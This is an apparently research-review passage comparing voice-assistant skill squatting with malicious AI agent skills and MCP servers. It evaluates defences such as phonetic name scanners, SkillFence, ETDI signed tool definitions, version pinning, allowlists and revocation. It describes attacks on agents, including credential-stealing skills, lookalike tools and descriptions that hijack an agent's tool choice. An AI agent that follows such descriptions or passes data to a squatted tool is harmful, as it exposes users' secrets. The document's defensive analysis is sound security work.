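The most obvious explanation for the difference from Alexa is that an agent skill or a locally run MCP server can often read whatever its user can. A voice skill could ask for a password, but it couldn't search the user's computer for one. On Macs and Unix computers, the program in the Paperclip case checked 127 locations for things like cloud passwords and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

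If access is the main reason, most abuse should involve software that runs on the victim's own machine, and the known cases fit this well. The fake GitHub package, the Paperclip skills and the two cryptocurrency servers all ran there. The exceptions are the two ClawHub skills that profited from affiliate links and pooled cryptocurrency. They needed an agent that would act on the user's behalf, but they didn't need to steal files.

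The payoff is harder to compare. Voice skills had valuable targets too, including Capital One and American Express, but a squatter would have had to persuade each victim to say a secret aloud, whereas malware collects every saved password at once. Still, $49,900 from 36 projects in about nine months is a modest income, at least before any sale of stolen data. There is no comparable figure for a dishonest voice skill.

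The experiment by Cheng and colleagues showed that Amazon's review of voice skills was hardly a serious obstacle, so the effort needed to publish explains less than it might seem to. It may explain the scale of the agent attacks, however, since getting thousands of voice skills through certification would have been harder. The operation that Island studied used about 6,600 GitHub profiles, and in the one that Apiiro found, a bot wrote 26,407 of 26,511 code changes.

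Attackers could also reuse existing malware. The group behind the fake Oura server had been spreading malicious installers since early 2024 and only had to present them as agent tools. *MalSkillBench* likewise describes most of its 703 examples as familiar software supply-chain attacks in a new setting. Attackers could not do this on Alexa, because a program written to steal files from a Windows computer is useless in a voice skill.

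Part of the difference may come from what outsiders could see. Security companies can read an agent skill's files, run them in isolation and sell products based on what they find. Researchers who studied Alexa could compare names and talk to the skills, but Amazon held the records of which skill had answered which request.

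## What vendors changed and which defences have been tested

Amazon and Google have known about voice squatting since February 2018, when Zhang and colleagues reported it to them. Both companies acknowledged that the problem was new and serious, and met the researchers several times over the next three months. They later described improvements, but the replies that researchers and journalists quote contain no figures on how well these worked.

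### What Amazon and Google changed

Amazon's first known change was to detect silent recordings, which masquerading skills could play to stay active after pretending to close. In May 2018, after talking to the company again, Zhang and colleagues wrote that Amazon still couldn't prevent squatting.

In 2020, Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks to certification. Google said it would keep improving its processes. It also removed a problematic action, fixed a flaw in its back-end systems and paid the researchers a bounty for reporting these issues. These repairs addressed particular faults and don't show that Google's reviewers became better at spotting bad submissions.

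Amazon responded more defensively in 2021, when Lentzsch and colleagues published their study. According to Threatpost (2021), a spokesperson said that the company reviewed skills during certification and monitored them once they were live. "Any offending skills we identify are blocked during certification or quickly deactivated," the spokesperson added. This applies only to skills Amazon identifies, so it doesn't contradict the researchers' finding that reviewers missed problems. Monitoring live skills could catch changes made after approval, but Amazon didn't say how often it had caught any.

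The closest thing to a later measurement is *SkillFence* (2022), which tested Alexa with requests for skills that had a similar-sounding competitor in the store. In 106 trials with synthetic speech, Alexa opened the right skill 62 times, the wrong one 30 times and none 14 times. With recorded human speech, it opened the wrong skill in 13 of 48 trials. It was therefore still easy to get Alexa to open the wrong skill, although the researchers deliberately chose a cluster of 53 easily confused skills. They didn't repeat an older test, so the results can't show whether Alexa had improved.

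The same researchers also counted 8,978 skills that still shared an invocation name with another skill. If that count comes from the 51,964 skills whose names they compared, the share is about 17%, the same as Lentzsch and colleagues found in January 2020.

Google shut down third-party conversational actions in June 2023, which ended the problem there. Amazon kept its skills and in 2025 introduced Alexa+, a version of the assistant that uses large language models. All the Alexa experiments described here used the older assistant, so their error rates may not apply to Alexa+.

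### Comparing names by how they sound

Zhang and colleagues proposed that stores also run the researchers' name scanner, which measures how alike two names sound, on new submissions. The scanner adds everyday words to each name, using 11 beginnings and six endings taken from the researchers' survey of users. It looks up pronunciations in a dictionary of more than 134,000 words. The dictionary lacked 1,564 of the 9,120 different words in Alexa's invocation names, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict pronunciations from spelling.

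A check like this would have flagged "sleep sounds please" before anyone could use it. It can miss names built with words that nobody mentioned in the survey, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover every variation.

It is harder to decide how alike two names must sound before a store acts. The looser of the scanner's two settings flagged almost a quarter of Alexa's third-party skills, far too many for reviewers to treat as suspicious, yet it was still too narrow to cover the mishearings in the laboratory. A store could reduce the workload by dealing first with identical names, which it can find without phonetic analysis. At the stricter setting, Amazon's reviewers would then have had 531 skills left to examine.

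The researchers ran the scanner on names already in the stores but didn't test which of the flagged skills could take each other's requests, so the scanner's false alarm rate is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues built a separate detector for masquerading, which a name check can't stop. It compares a skill's replies with phrases that only the assistant should use, and checks whether the user seems to be addressing the assistant or another skill. The detector caught all 25 attacks the researchers had inserted into recorded conversations. It also flagged 341 of the 9,582 real requests to their sleep-sound skills as attempts to leave the skill, 326 of them correctly. The researchers couldn't tell how many such attempts it had missed, and they expected attackers to look for ways around it. The vendor would have to run the detector, because it needs both sides of the conversation.

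### SkillFence

SkillFence is a browser extension that works without any change to Alexa. It uses a person's other accounts to infer which skills they are likely to want. For example, someone who often visits Fitbit's website probably wants Fitbit's skill when they say "Fitbit".

First, a server looks for a link from a company's website to its skill in Amazon's store. An imitator can copy the company's web addresses into its own store page, but it can't put a link on the company's website without breaking into the site. The extension then searches the user's browsing history and list of Android apps for companies with such a link. Finally, it enables the matching skills in the user's Alexa account and disables others with similar-sounding names.

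The last step relies on Alexa opening an enabled skill rather than a disabled competitor, as the researchers found it did. When they enabled the intended skill and disabled its competitor in the 106 trials above, Alexa opened the right skill 96 times, opened none 10 times, and never opened the wrong one.

To see how this would work for real people, the researchers collected data from 116 Alexa users. They summarise the results in two figures:

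- SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills that users needed. It wrongly disabled the other 9.17%, or about one in 11. A user who asked for one of those would have to enable it again first.
- The false acceptance rate was 19.83%. This is the share of lookalikes that SkillFence should have disabled but left available, about one in five.

The study treated a skill as a squatter if the person didn't use it and its name sounded close enough to one they did use. Many of these skills were probably innocent, and Alexa doesn't open every available lookalike, so the false acceptance rate doesn't mean that one request in five went to an attacker. When the researchers tried the skills that participants used, SkillFence reduced wrong openings from 6.2% to 1.8% for the average user. Correct openings rose from 68% to 86%.

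Ordinary users would probably have less protection than these results suggest. Of the 3,659 skills that linked to an outside account, only 474 (13%) had a usable link from the company's website. The researchers found no such link for 72 of the 162 skills their participants used, so they verified those skills by hand and added them to the system. Companies could easily provide such a link, and the maker of the shopping-list app OurGroceries did so when the researchers asked.

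Users also had to give the extension access to their browsing history, though the matching ran on their own computers. Setup took about an hour, or about 1,200 changes at roughly three seconds per skill, because Amazon offered no way to change many skills at once. Amazon could also have mistaken the activity for a bot's and blocked it. The researchers didn't test whether people would put up with this.

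SkillFence also can't help if the user has no other relationship with the provider. For example, a user's browsing history is unlikely to show which of the 81 "space facts" skills they want. The researchers concentrated on skills with linked accounts, where a squatter has the most to gain.

### Similarity checks for agent tools

An agent tool registry could compare each new listing's name with existing names. This would catch simple copies, but it would miss the tools with unrelated names that attracted calls through claims of authority. If the registry also compared descriptions and input schemas, it could find a tool that copied all three. A reworded description would be harder to spot, because honest tools that do the same job also have similar descriptions.

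Strict rules on names could burden small publishers, because a company with lawyers can prove its claim to a name more easily than a hobbyist can. *SkillFence* adds that a ban on similar names could encourage people to register a well-known name and demand payment for it. Amazon would also have had to decide which of its thousands of duplicates to remove.

Verified namespaces avoid much of this conflict because two publishers can both offer a `weather-server` under different accounts, so an honest newcomer doesn't lose a name to whoever registered it first. When names are similar, the registry can look more closely or show the publisher's name more prominently, and reject only clear impersonation, though this still leaves some work for reviewers.

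### Provider identity for each tool

Anbiaee and colleagues suggest linking every tool to a verified provider through signed definitions, permanent identifiers tied to the provider, and hashes of input schemas. The client would enforce the checks. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

The proposal would keep a copied tool from taking a request for a named provider, whereas permissions and sandboxes restrict what a tool can do after the model has chosen it. The proposal doesn't settle which provider should handle a request that names none. Anbiaee and colleagues didn't test any of these measures, so their experiment supports the need for provider identity but doesn't show how well a particular design would work.

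### ETDI

Bhatt and colleagues describe a more complete design called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). One of their examples involves a document scanner from a trusted company called TrustedSoft and an imitation with the same name, description and schema. Under ETDI, the genuine tool would go through the following steps:

1. TrustedSoft writes a definition that includes the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. It signs the definition with a private cryptographic key.
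2. The client checks the signature with TrustedSoft's public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is invalid or missing, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or block it.
3. The first time the client finds the tool, it asks the user for approval. It then stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. When the client next receives the definition, it compares it with the stored record. If nothing has changed, it doesn't ask again. A new version requires fresh approval, and so does a definition that has changed without a new version number.

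The imitator can copy everything except the signature, because it doesn't have TrustedSoft's private key. But it can validly sign its own definition with a different key, so the client must know which key belongs to TrustedSoft. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that applications could come with a list of keys or get them from a trusted registry. Whoever maintains the list then has to decide who the real TrustedSoft is, much as a store has to decide who is entitled to a name.

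ETDI would also only partly protect against changes after approval. It would detect a new description, schema or list of permissions. Providers can also include a hash of the server's interface, so that changing the interface requires a new version. But ETDI would not detect a server that starts doing something else behind the same interface.

In one of the paper's own examples, a wallpaper tool changes its server-side code so that it also searches the user's documents, but keeps its old version number. If the tool's definition and interface stay the same, ETDI's signature and hash checks won't detect the change.

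Bhatt and colleagues propose adding a policy engine, which might help. It would check each action before it happens, including which tool is making the request, what the action is and which file it involves. It could let the wallpaper tool change the desktop but refuse it access to documents. This works only if the tool can't reach the files by another route, so the researchers say someone would have to certify the relevant MCP software.

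The ETDI paper comes with demonstration code but no measurements of ETDI's speed, its error rate or how users respond to it. According to the paper, the checks are likely to slow down calls, especially if the policy engine runs on another machine. Providers would have to look after their keys, and clients would have to support the system. A single provider gains little by signing its tools while most clients ignore the signatures.

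### What a signature can't prove

A dishonest provider can still sign its tools validly. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with validly signed tools that do their advertised job but also leak data. A signature identifies the software's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the software since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the software is safe.

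This objection is strong against treating signed tools as trustworthy, but weaker against using signatures to prevent squatting. A signature can help a user who wants TrustedSoft's scanner confirm that a tool comes from TrustedSoft, but protecting the user if TrustedSoft itself misbehaves needs a separate defence.

For the second problem, Aun and colleagues run each call in temporary copies of the tool that receive only the data their destinations are allowed to see. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while other defences and a reduced version of their own system leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. This is some of the best experimental evidence for any defence in this section, but it concerns leaks, not misbinding. A squatter would still receive any data the user's organisation had cleared for its tool.

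### Pinning a tool to its approved version

A client can also pin a tool by comparing each new definition with the approved one. This doesn't require ETDI's signatures or the provider's cooperation. *MCP-38* recommends storing hashes of approved definitions, keeping permanent logs of changes, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Pinning guards against rewritten descriptions but not against new code on a remote server. It also doesn't help if the user approved a squatter's tool in the first place, because the client then pins the wrong tool.

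Software that runs on the user's machine allows a stronger check, because the client can pin the whole package as well as the definition. But *MCP-38* points out that some servers load their main code from elsewhere when they run. That code can then change while the package stays the same.

### Lists of approved tools

An allowlist restricts an agent to approved tools. It removes most squatters' tools before the model chooses one, so their descriptions cannot influence the choice.

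An allowlist depends on whoever makes it, and one administrator's mistake can affect a whole company. It also doesn't help the model choose between two approved email tools, and it must be combined with pinning if an approved tool can change.

The main drawback is that people can use fewer tools. A company that needs 20 services can probably review them, but a hobbyist may have installed an agent specifically to find new ones. Small providers may also struggle to get on anyone's list, since busy administrators tend to choose familiar names. These limits seem acceptable for payments, email and confidential files, but may not be for a tool that looks up sunrise times.

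### Asking the user

Prompting the user can stop a wrong call if the prompt shows the verified provider and the user notices something wrong. Three of the five models in the two-server experiment never prompted the user, so the application has to control when prompts appear.

The usual objection is that people soon stop reading prompts. A user with ten connected servers whose definitions each change once a month would get about 120 reapproval requests a year, on top of any prompts for individual calls. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude from research on Android permissions that prompts work better when they are clear and cause little friction. It is less certain how quickly people tire of approving agent tools.

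Asking users to approve only important changes would reduce the number of prompts. In one passage, Bhatt and colleagues give permissions and schemas as examples of changes that should require fresh approval, although their sample code requires it after any change to the definition. The narrower rule would spare users from approving spelling corrections. But it could also let a provider rewrite a tool's description to attract more requests, so it would be a poor defence against hijacked tool selection.

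A better compromise might be to show users exactly what has changed and let organisations approve routine updates centrally. Someone still has to read the changes, but that can be one administrator instead of every employee.

### Removal from the registry

Removing a listing protects only people who haven't installed the tool yet, because agent registries, unlike Amazon, usually can't disable a tool for existing users. The version of ETDI that uses OAuth, a common system for granting access to online services, would make removal more effective. A trusted identity service would issue each tool's credentials and could later revoke them, and clients that checked for revocation would reject the tool. But the service could also cut off an honest provider by mistake, and a small provider might struggle to get the mistake corrected quickly.

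### What is in use

Most measures that MCP projects and agent vendors had adopted by late 2026 apply when someone publishes or installs a tool. Stronger checks on a tool's identity and on later changes to it were mostly proposals or optional.

| Defence | In use by late 2026 | Optional or only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks at registration | The official MCP registry verifies namespaces, and ClawHub has a procedure for disputed names | Comparing descriptions and schemas to find lookalikes |
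| Provider identity | Entries in the official registry carry a verified namespace | A verified provider for every tool that the model can choose |
| Signed and versioned definitions | No requirement in MCP | ETDI |
| Pinning and fresh approval | Separate products such as MCP-Scan support pinning | A rule that all clients must ask again after a change |
| Allowlists | Claude lets company administrators authorise connectors, and gateway products control access to tools | Restricting all agents to approved tools by default |
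| Asking the user | MCP recommends confirmation, and applications choose how to provide it | Mandatory prompts that show a verified provider |
| Removal | Registries remove or hide listings | Revoking a tool's credentials so that connected clients reject it |

The availability of a product doesn't show how many people use it. Someone who connects a server to a basic client may have none of the optional protections, while an employee of a cautious company may have several.

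### How much the available products cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 defence products and research systems with a list of 49 attacks on MCP. It divides MCP into six layers, including the registry, the application and the network, and identifies which layer could first stop each attack and which is the fallback if that fails. For a tool that turns malicious after approval, the first layer is the registry, but it has access only to what the provider submitted. The changed behaviour may first become visible in the application.

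Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged the defences by their design and didn't run the attacks. They count an attack as covered if a defence could reasonably detect, block or limit it, so a product they credit with covering squatting might still miss many lookalikes.

They found that most defences either scan tools before use or monitor them while they run. They found much less protection for the network and for the application's control over tools. They are less clear about registries, which one passage ranks among the best-protected layers and the discussion calls underdefended. Both can be true if a few products cover registries well and most barely cover them.

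The most relevant finding for hijacked tool selection is that only two of the 13, MindGuard and AIM-Guard-MCP, intervene in the model's decisions. MindGuard looks for tool descriptions that push the model into an unrelated call or alter the arguments of a legitimate one. A squatted tool may do neither, because the model can choose it for the job the user requested and send it correct arguments.
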